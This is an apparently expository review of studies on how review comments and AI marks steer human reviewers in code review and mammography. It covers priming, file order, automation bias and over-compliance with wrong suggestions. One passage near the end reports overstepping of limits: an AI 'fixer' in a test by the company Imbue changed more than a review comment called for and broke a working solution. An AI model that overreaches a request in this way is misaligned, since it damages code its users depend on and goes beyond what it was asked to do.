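Code reviewers have long read each other's comments, and in most review tools the second reviewer of a change can see the first reviewer's comments before reading any code. If comments draw attention away from the rest of the code regardless of who writes them, a colleague's comments should do so too.

The most direct test found that a colleague's comment helped people find another bug of the same kind. There was no clear sign that the comment made them miss other kinds, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it used only one comment on one bug.

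### One comment and three bugs

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one self-contained Java change in an online tool modelled on Gerrit, a widely used review system. Two-thirds of them were working programmers, and 63% reviewed code at least once a week. The tool randomly assigned 43 of them to see a comment presented as an earlier reviewer's but written by the researchers, and 42 to see no comment. The researchers asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible in as little time as possible and to ignore style and design.

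The researchers expected the comment to help reviewers find more bugs of the same kind (priming) and to draw them away from bugs of other kinds (displacement). A reviewer who reads "this value could be null" might start checking for nulls everywhere, and might also stop thinking about whether the calculations are right. Either effect can occur without the other, and only displacement is harmful.

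Measuring both requires at least two bugs besides the one in the comment, one of the same kind and one of a different kind, so Spadini and colleagues put three bugs in each of two code changes. One change had two null bugs, where a method would crash if it received an empty value, and one bug that produced a wrong result. The comment pointed out one of the null bugs. Reviewers don't usually look for null bugs because they expect the calling code to have already checked for empty values.

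The other change had two corner-case bugs, where the code gave a wrong result for an unusual input, and one null bug, a kind reviewers normally look for. The comment on this change pointed out one of the corner-case bugs.

| Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-bug comment: the other null bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.19 (2.19 to 67.94) |
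| Null-bug comment: the wrong-result bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.00) |
| Corner-case comment: the other corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54 to 5.81) |
| Corner-case comment: the null bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.64) |

### Priming is real, at least for bugs that people don't look for

Seeing a comment about one null bug raised reviewers' detection rate for the other about fivefold, from 12% to 62%. The paper says that reviewers who saw the comment were "12 times more likely" to find the other bug, but 12 is the ratio of the odds, not the detection rates.

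The comment about a corner case had no clear effect on whether reviewers found the other corner case. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise not think about, but add little when reviewers are already looking for them. That is plausible, but their data don't establish it. A rough comparison of the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. The two changes also contained different code.

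An experiment without any review comments better supports the reminder idea. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed a 160-line change with two security vulnerabilities. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other relied on MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. Of the participants with no special instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Of those told that the researchers were interested in security issues, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. A 22-item checklist that covered both vulnerabilities brought no further improvement. Apparently many reviewers could have found these problems but weren't looking for them.

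The researchers had deliberately removed every other bug from that change, so the experiment can't tell us what the security-minded reviewers would have overlooked.

### Displacement is neither shown nor ruled out

Spadini and colleagues found no statistically significant displacement, but in both changes, reviewers who saw the comment found the other kind of bug less often, by 16 percentage points in one and 5 in the other. The average of the two differences, weighted by their precision, is a loss of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 30 to a gain of 9. The claim in their abstract that priming "does not influence reviewers' likelihood of detecting other types of bugs" is therefore too strong.

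The researchers considered whether they had too few participants, and argue that with ten times as many people and the same detection rates, the effect would have been statistically significant but trivial. This is fair for the 5-point difference, but the 16-point difference would not be trivial. If it is real, about one reviewer in six would miss a bug because of a correct comment about something else.

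Some participants' explanations also sound like displacement. Those who missed the null bug in the corner-case change often said they had concentrated on bugs in the algorithm. But the paper doesn't report how many of them had seen the comment, and they may have been guessing at why they missed the bug.

To check whether the participants were unusually hard to prime, the researchers gave them a separate test of availability bias, the tendency to be swayed by whatever comes to mind most easily. Words containing the letter T flashed on the screen for 150 milliseconds each, and participants then judged whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% leaned towards T, as predicted, which the researchers took as evidence that developers can be primed like anyone else.

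The 70% is hard to interpret because everyone saw the T words. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many people would have favoured such a common letter anyway. Participants also had to make an estimate, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, rather than carry out a search.

Both of the remaining bugs in each change were unflagged, so *u* is the share of them that reviewers found. Reviewers who saw the null-bug comment found 64%, against 47% for those who didn't. The corner-case comment made almost no difference (52% against 48%). So neither comment lowered *u*, and the null-bug comment seems to have raised it. A researcher who measured only *u* would see a benefit and could miss a loss on other kinds of bug. Studies that separate flagged from unflagged defects would therefore do well to also split the unflagged ones by whether the AI had commented on something similar.

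### File order moves attention with no comment at all

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order affects which bugs people find. Their 106 participants reviewed a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained one bug, and the researchers didn't tell participants that there were any. For about half the participants, the researchers swapped the two files by renaming them, so the list still looked alphabetical.

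One bug was a corner case in which customers at membership level 2 didn't get the discount the documentation promised. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The odds of finding it were therefore 64% lower in the last position. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

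Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case was affected more because it takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagree, while a missing "break" is a familiar pattern that is easy to spot. With only one bug of each sort, this is a guess, but if it's right, reviewers whose attention is limited are most likely to miss the bugs that need careful reading.

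The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, though time on screen is a less precise measure of attention than eye tracking. Afterwards, more than 70% of participants said a file's position had made no difference to whether they found each bug. Reviewers' own impressions of what influenced them are therefore poor evidence, presumably including their impressions of how AI comments influenced them.

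The same experiment offers a small test of satisfaction of search. Of the 52 participants who found the corner case, 26 also found the missing "break", as did 24 of the 54 who missed the corner case. Finding one bug evidently didn't stop people from finding the other, but good reviewers tend to find both, which could hide a modest effect.

In real projects, files later in the list also get fewer comments. Fregnan and colleagues found this in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, even after allowing for the size of each file's changes and whether it was a test file. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) puts the decline in their data at around 16% per file.

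It is less clear whether this lets more bugs through. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having an undetected bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth, a very weak relationship. The measure is also crude. It identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in the developer's notes, and it counts more than half of these files as having undetected bugs. Also, only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the effect of position is mixed up with the effect of size.

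The experiment is the stronger evidence here, though it involved no AI and no comments. Reviewers have limited attention, and something as trivial as a file's name can determine what they focus on. This makes it more plausible that nine AI comments would redirect their attention, but doesn't show that they do.

### Verdicts follow earlier verdicts

Reviewers' decisions also tend to agree with what earlier reviewers wrote. Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021), in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, studied 83,750 code changes from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source projects where reviewers vote on each change. A reviewer was more likely to vote in favour when more of the earlier votes were positive and when earlier reviewers had left fewer comments. Thongtanunam and Hassan's slides quote a reviewer who gave a change the top score of +2 partly because a colleague had "already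 +1'd this patch".

Good changes attract approval from everyone, so much of this agreement would exist even if nobody could see the earlier votes. The analysis controlled for measurable features such as the number of lines added, but no such measure captures whether a change is good. Following earlier votes was only weakly associated with later defects, and the researchers concluded that it shouldn't cause much concern about quality.

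An earlier experiment by Wyrich and colleagues, described in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), provides cleaner evidence that judgements of code can be anchored. They displayed a made-up comprehensibility score beside pieces of code, and it had a large effect on how easy participants rated the code to understand. Collins's objection may apply here too, since anyone who took the score for a real measurement had some reason to follow it. Even so, the result suggests that a number on the screen can shift a reviewer's opinion of code, and someone reading Copilot's approval assessment is in roughly the same position.

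### Why one human comment can't stand in for an AI review

It would be tempting to set Spadini and colleagues' result against the GPT-4 experiment and conclude that human comments are harmless while AI comments are not. But the author of the comments is only one of many differences between the two experiments, and it may not be the important one. (Whether people treat the same suggestion differently under a human's or an AI's name is a separate question.)

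The most obvious difference is the number of comments. Spadini and colleagues' participants read one comment, while those who started from GPT-4's review received about nine issues on average. Nine issues take much longer to check than one, particularly when some are vague or wrong, which leaves less time for the rest of the review. The file-order experiment suggests that reviewers will do worse on whatever they reach last.

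The human comment was also always correct, and the participants knew they were supposed to find as many bugs as they could. Both conditions probably encourage a thorough search. A reviewer with several other pull requests waiting might be more willing to accept a colleague's comment as the whole review.

The human experiment puts a rough limit on the harm from a single comment, because its interval ends at a loss of 30 points. The GPT-4 result implies a larger loss, 36 points on unflagged defects, if people and GPT-4 find defects independently. So either a full AI review does more harm than one comment from a colleague, or the assumption of independence overstates the loss.

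A full review may also change how a reviewer sees the code it doesn't comment on. A colleague who writes one comment might have read only that function, but nine comments spread across a program look like the result of a complete inspection. A reviewer who assumes the whole program was inspected has a reason to skip the rest.

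## What do machine marks do to human search in mammography?

Radiologists worked with machine marks long before programmers did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and American clinics adopted it widely. The software analyses the whole image, so a radiologist who sees two marks knows that it found nothing else worth marking.

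This kind of software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), is a useful comparison because biopsies and later screening show which women had cancer. Researchers can count the cancers the software missed and how many of those people still found. They have also tracked readers' eye movements. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit people had assumed CAD would bring.

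### Cancers that the software didn't mark

In an early British trial, 50 practitioners read 180 cases with and without a CAD tool called ImageChecker. The marks made no significant difference to sensitivity (the medical name for recall) or to specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers don't call back for tests. But the tool missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails.

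Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases with the tool's marks and called back only 52% of the women with cancer. This rate was so low that the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without marks, and those readers called back 68%.

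| Cancers in the test set | Called back by readers with marks | Called back by readers without marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| 11 where it marked only other places | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| 9 where it marked nothing at all | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

The second row resembles a pull request with a bug on one line and AI comments on others. The third resembles one with no AI comments. Compared with the other readers, those with the tool did worst when it marked nothing.

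The first row shows that readers with marks did worse even on cancers the tool had marked correctly, and correct marks are unlikely to have caused that. The difference could be chance, but the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the group with marks may have been more reluctant to call women back. That group also called back fewer healthy women (10% against 14%), though this difference could be chance too. If we treat the first row's 9 points as a difference between the groups and subtract them from the other two rows, the remaining loss is 4 points where the marks were elsewhere and 16 where there were none.

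Some of the cancers were probably invisible, too. Six experienced readers looked at them again, knowing where each one was, and from their answers the researchers classed six of the 30 as undetectable by mammography. Without those six, the differences in the second and third rows shrink to 12 and 21 points, or 3 and 12 after the same subtraction. The correction is crude, but it leaves very little loss when the tool had marked something else and a noticeable loss when it had marked nothing.

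Readers had some reason to trust the absence of marks. In the earlier trial, a third of all cases were cancers, but in each set of 60 at most a quarter of the unmarked cases were, and possibly as few as 8%. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the tool would miss so many. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Collins's objection to the Rastogi experiments also applies here, since these readers were relying on their experience with the tool.

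### Did they look less, or look and dismiss?

Alberdi and colleagues couldn't tell whether readers had searched less or had seen the cancers and dismissed them. Eye tracking shows that marks narrow the search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without a modern AI tool. The area around the points where they fixed their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with the tool and 11.1% without it. With the tool, they looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, while total reading time hardly changed. The marks don't seem to have led them to the cancers any sooner.

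Yet the radiologists' ratings separated cancers from healthy cases more accurately, improving from 0.93 to 0.97 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers describe the narrower search as more efficient. That seems fair for the test set as a whole, but an average over 75 cancers could hide a loss on the few that the AI missed.

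Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026) looked for that loss by choosing a test set of cases that the AI often got wrong. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

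On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers' sensitivity fell by nearly half with the tool, but their eye movements changed much less. They made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. This rate doesn't show which parts of the image a reader skipped, so it can't rule out a larger change in search. Still, I suspect that readers looked at many of these cancers and then judged them harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some support. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when a mark pointed to the wrong place, though the same laboratory hasn't found this every time.

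The Taib experiment shares a weakness with the 2004 one, because every reader worked without AI first and any change between the two rounds could have other causes. One result suggests that something else did change. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram with three false AI marks, on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and two did with it.

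If marks simply drew readers to whatever they pointed at, false alarms should have become more common. The tool gave those three marks low suspicion scores, between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers. Or perhaps readers were less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would also explain some of the missed cancers.

The two eye-tracking studies can both be right. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers, so a 32-point loss on those would cost about 11 points of overall sensitivity. Readers would have to gain 17 points on the cancers it did flag to make up for it. With an AI that missed only 10%, the same behaviour would cost about 3 points, and a gain of 4 points on the flagged cancers would be enough. (These figures treat medians as averages, so they are only rough.)

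### Experience helps more against false alarms than against silence

A mark shows a radiologist where to look. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested a suggested verdict instead, which is closer to the original meaning of anchoring. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

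| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% correctly alone, right suggestions would have added 20 points and wrong ones would have taken away 40. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, which gave everyone a reason to trust the supposed AI. Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice less often, in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

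*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without the marks to 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

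The experienced British readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment also coped well with false alarms but still missed many more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. This may be because an expert can examine and reject the particular spot that the AI has falsely marked, but has no mark to direct them to a cancer it missed. If the same is true of programmers, a senior reviewer might be good at rejecting bad AI comments and still miss the bugs that the AI overlooked.

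### In the MASAI trial, the AI also decided who got a second reader

Reader studies use test sets with a high proportion of cancers and, in some cases, of AI mistakes. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, fewer than 1% of ordinary screening cases contain cancer, and people miss a large share of targets this rare. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in ordinary screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

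*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. This was a 29% increase, with 44% less reading work.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that missed them and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that standard.

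Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of this improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening, because interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, fell only slightly. Even with the control group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The European position paper describes this as unlikely to be the main explanation for the increase in detection, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

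The trial doesn't show that marks are harmless, because it tested them together with an AI score that determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The AI also highlighted suspicious spots for the radiologists. The results reflect both uses of the AI, and the benefit could come largely from sending the second radiologist to the riskiest cases. Readers may still have neglected unmarked tissue, as long as the rest of the arrangement made up for it.

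Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the problem by having two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI acted as a third reader that could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this also did better than conventional reading. An AI can therefore add to what people find without steering their search.

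MASAI covered a single screening round in one country, and AJMC (2026) notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results. But MASAI counted the cancers that screening missed, and experiments on code review lack a comparable count. The nearest equivalent would be to randomly assign pull requests to review with or without AI comments, then count the bugs that turn up after merging.

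### Code has to be understood

The arithmetic of flagged and unflagged cancers also applies to code review, and reviewers may likewise take the absence of a comment to mean that the code is fine, but the size of the effects doesn't carry over. Radiologists in the 2025 eye-tracking study spent about 30 seconds on each case, while unaided reviewers in the GPT-4 experiment spent an average of 42 minutes on each program. A radiologist can take in much of an image at a glance and recognise a suspicious shape, but a programmer can look straight at a faulty line for ten seconds and miss the fault, which only becomes apparent once they have worked out what the line is supposed to do.

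Satisfaction of search could also do more harm in code review than in mammography, even if it is no more common. Once a radiologist has found one suspicious spot, the woman goes for further tests, which may reveal anything else that is wrong. When a reviewer finds one bug and sends the change back, the author fixes that bug, but no comparable follow-up checks for others, so they may go through with the next version.

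A mark on a mammogram only shows a location, while an AI review comment also gives an argument. The argument might make a wrong comment easier to catch, since the reviewer can check it against the code, but it might also make the comment more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to follow bad advice, but it found no study that tested this directly.

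A defect in code may not be on the screen. For example, if a change makes a function return an empty value instead of raising an error, every changed line may be correct, and the bug is in another file that calls the function and doesn't expect the empty value. To find it, the reviewer has to suspect that it exists and open a file outside the pull request. If the reviewer reads only the changed lines, eye tracking on those lines would show a thorough review even though the reviewer missed the bug.

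## When do reviewers accept a suggestion that is wrong?

A reviewer can read every line of a change and still accept a bad edit. Similarly, radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often misjudged mammograms labeled with the wrong category.

The evidence on programmers is more limited. It suggests that bad edits get through more often when they are hard to check, and that it matters less whether they appear to be written by a person or an AI. The claim about authorship is less certain.

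### Complex code lets more wrong revisions through

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano, Hellendoorn and Bacchelli (2026) gave 385 participants a code change to review and asked them to accept or reject a proposed revision, which is a specific edit written in response to a reviewer's comment. Each participant saw either a correct or an incorrect revision, in either simple or complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

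The researchers sorted these decisions into what they call compliance patterns.

| | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | Appropriate compliance | Under-compliance |
| Incorrect revision | Over-compliance | Appropriate compliance |

Participants who reviewed complex code accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

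Singh and colleagues had predicted the complexity effect, reasoning that difficult code increases mental load and uncertainty, which makes reviewers more likely to judge quickly and rely on whatever suggestion they have. But faults may also be harder to see in complex code. A reviewer who tries as hard as ever but finds the code more confusing will also make more mistakes.

A rise in over-compliance fits both explanations, but reviewers' responses to correct revisions could help separate them. If complexity only makes it harder to tell good edits from bad ones, reviewers should also reject more of the good ones. If it makes them rely more on the suggestion, they should accept more edits of both kinds.

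Whichever explanation is right, this result is a problem for teams using an AI reviewer, because human reviewers are most likely to miss that a suggestion is wrong in complicated code, where they would most like help when tired.

### A missing label effect could still be a large one

How much we can conclude from the lack of a label effect depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected. The table gives rough estimates for 385 people split equally between the conditions, assuming half would accept an incorrect revision and the significance threshold is the usual 5%.

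| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest real difference with an 80% chance of being detected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right decisions, AI label against human label | About 192 | 14 percentage points |
| Acceptance of incorrect revisions, AI label against human label | About 96 | 20 points |
| Whether complexity raises that acceptance more under one label than the other | About 48, in four groups | 40 points |

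If only a fifth of people would accept an incorrect revision, the figures in the last two rows shrink by about a fifth.

If the AI label changed acceptance of incorrect revisions by 10 points, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. Even if the observed acceptance rates were equal under both labels, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 14 points either way. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported evidence that the label changes the effect of complexity (last row). They treat any differences they saw there as preliminary, which seems right because the experiment could have detected only an enormous effect.

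The same arithmetic suggests that the complexity effect isn't tiny. In a simple comparison of this size, the gap between simple and complex code would have to be at least 11 to 14 points to be statistically significant. Experiments that can only just detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true gap may be smaller.

Developers say that authorship matters to them. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. The same paper describes an older experiment with a similar result. Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted the machine's slightly less often.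 However, the "machine" was an automated repair tool that predates today's language models.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they were to accept a revision without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the revision and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The question about the human's revision always came first, and the question about the AI's revision referred to additional human explanation, so the researchers regard these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. More experienced reviewers were no more or less wary of AI than others.

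The surveys and the experiment may differ because the label has a modest effect that 385 people were too few to reveal. Another possible explanation is that authorship is more informative about a whole pull request than about one small edit, since a colleague who wrote 300 lines can explain them next month, while a reviewer can mostly judge a two-line revision without knowing who wrote it. People may also be wrong about what influences them, as many participants in the file-order experiment seem to have been.

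An overall score might also not show a general wariness of AI. If the label made reviewers reject more revisions of every kind, they would correctly reject more bad ones but wrongly reject more good ones, and the share of correct decisions might not change.

### Checking an AI's numbers in company reports

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), two errors moved in opposite directions in this way. The experiment asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Participants did not need to understand a program, as code reviewers do, but they faced a similar choice between accepting a machine's suggestion and marking it as wrong. The sample was about seven times larger than in the code experiment.

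Each participant saw ten tables. A sentence above each table gave a figure "according to the AI", such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the participant judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

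The chance of a right decision depended heavily on what participants had to do to check the suggestion.

| Suggestion | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: a misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Wrong: a real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Wrong: a number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |
| Right, but only specialist knowledge shows why (a BlackBerry report) | 21% |

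Comparing digits is easy, and most people did it well. To catch the third kind of mistake, they had to apply rules explained in the tutorial and repeated at the bottom of each screen, and more than two-thirds accepted the wrong number. With the BlackBerry table, most people rejected a correct number. So participants judged a suggestion by how it looked when they couldn't easily test it, rather than uniformly trusting or distrusting the supposed AI.

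This fits the complexity result, and AI review comments also vary in how hard they are to check. A reviewer can quickly check a comment that the program never closes a file opened on line 40, if the function is short. Checking a comment that two processes could each end up waiting for the other forever may take an hour, and a suggested fix may look sensible whether or not it works.

The explanations AI tools attach to their comments may not stop reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested language models, not people, but it summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased people's over-reliance on AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. This suggests that an explanation helps most when it points to something the reviewer can test, such as a specific input that makes the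 program fail.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a value as incorrect, and the other half also had to type the correct one.

Participants who had to type marked fewer values as incorrect and accepted more of the wrong ones. The paper's abstract presents this as a cognitive shortcut that reduces engagement. But these participants also rejected fewer right values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to mark values as incorrect, without making them less accurate overall.

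Even the steady accuracy needs some care to interpret because of the BlackBerry table. Its suggested number was one of the few correct suggestions, and most people rejected it, but anyone who accepted it to avoid typing was marked correct. The researchers acknowledge that a different report would have been more informative.

Whether accepting or rejecting a suggestion takes less effort depends on the code review tool. On GitHub, a developer can apply a suggested edit with one click, but rejecting it politely means writing a reply. Accepting was also easier in the GPT-4 experiment by Tufano and colleagues, where participants kept 89% of the AI's issues. *Bias in the Loop* gives some reason to expect that people would reject more suggestions, including good ones, if rejecting were easier. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many suggestions are wrong and how much damage a wrong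 one does.

Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those marked as wrong. Code review partly works this way already, because a reviewer can reject an edit and leave the author to find a better one.

### Sceptics did better, but the AI was usually wrong

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Participants with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong values. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall.

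Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so the scoring favoured sceptical reviewers. Someone who rejected every value without reading the tables would have scored 57%, not far below the real average of about 67%, while someone who accepted every value would have scored 43%. The scores therefore don't show that teams should give AI comments to their most sceptical reviewers.

Suppose a sceptic catches 10 more of every 100 wrong suggestions than an enthusiast, but also rejects 5 more of every 100 right ones. With this experiment's mix of right and wrong suggestions, the sceptic would be about 3.6 percentage points more accurate. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, the sceptic would be 3.5 points less accurate. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so a team that worries more about broken code than about missing good advice might still prefer the sceptic. The researchers also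 couldn't assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect their reviews.

In working projects, developers may ignore valid AI comments more often than they accept wrong ones. In the study of code changes cited earlier, people acted on fewer than one in five valid AI comments, whichever tool wrote them. Some of the ignored comments were no doubt correct but not worth the trouble. Still, a team whose developers already ignore most AI comments has little to gain from being more suspicious of them.

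A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Half of the participants could earn £0.75 on top of £1.95 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. Perhaps the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Participants may also have been doing their best already, and a bonus wouldn't have helped those who didn't know the rules for reporting emissions.

First impressions didn't matter much either. Half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions first and the other half saw three right ones, but both groups treated the later suggestions in much the same way. This is evidence against the idea that a tool can win or lose people's trust in its first few comments. But early mistakes can only reduce trust if people notice them, and three tables may be too few for anyone to learn much about a tool. The readers in Alberdi's mammography study had far longer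 to get to know theirs.

Because the experiment had no unaided group, we can't tell whether the suggestions did more good than harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. All three differ between a crowdworker checking emissions tables and an engineer who will have to fix the program if it breaks, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to code review.

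### The first cost of a wrong comment is a harmful edit

When people write code with AI help, they often catch a bad suggestion soon after accepting it. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) looked for signs of bias in programmers' actions while they worked with AI. The most frequent bias, which the researchers call instant gratification, appeared in 156 actions involving AI, and programmers later reversed 46 of them (29.5%). One participant accepted a Copilot suggestion while restructuring a function and said it was correct. She then hit an error, realised the approach was wrong, and wrote the function herself.

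She found out because she was running the code. A reviewer who accepts an edit in the browser may never run it, and then depends on the project's tests to catch the fault. The tests may not cover that case, which is presumably one reason projects have people review code. The 29.5% also doesn't measure how many bad suggestions survived, since it counts only the actions that somebody undid, and some of those may have been harmless.

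A correct review comment can still lead to a harmful edit. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a post on the company Imbue's own blog, describes a test on 15 programming tasks that an AI system had already solved. An AI reviewer raised issues in 8 of them, and a second AI, the "fixer", acted on its comments. Six of the issues were requests for more tests, and two concerned real errors or possible edge cases. Most of the solutions still worked afterward, but one broke because the fixer changed more than the comment called for. Imbue calls this "overreach" and reports that longer comments with full reasoning made it more likely than short summaries did.

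One failure in eight is too few to estimate a rate, and the test involved no people. A human author might well ignore the extra material or make a smaller change. The test still shows a kind of harm that studies of over-compliance can't detect, because they measure only whether someone accepted a wrong edit. Here the comment may have been reasonable, and the fixer's response to it caused the problem.

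### The second cost is the time it takes to refute

A reviewer who rejects a wrong comment avoids the harmful edit but loses time, because refuting a claim about a bug can take much longer than confirming one. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a function crashes on an empty value by finding one place in the program that passes it an empty value, but may have to check every place that calls the function to refute the claim.

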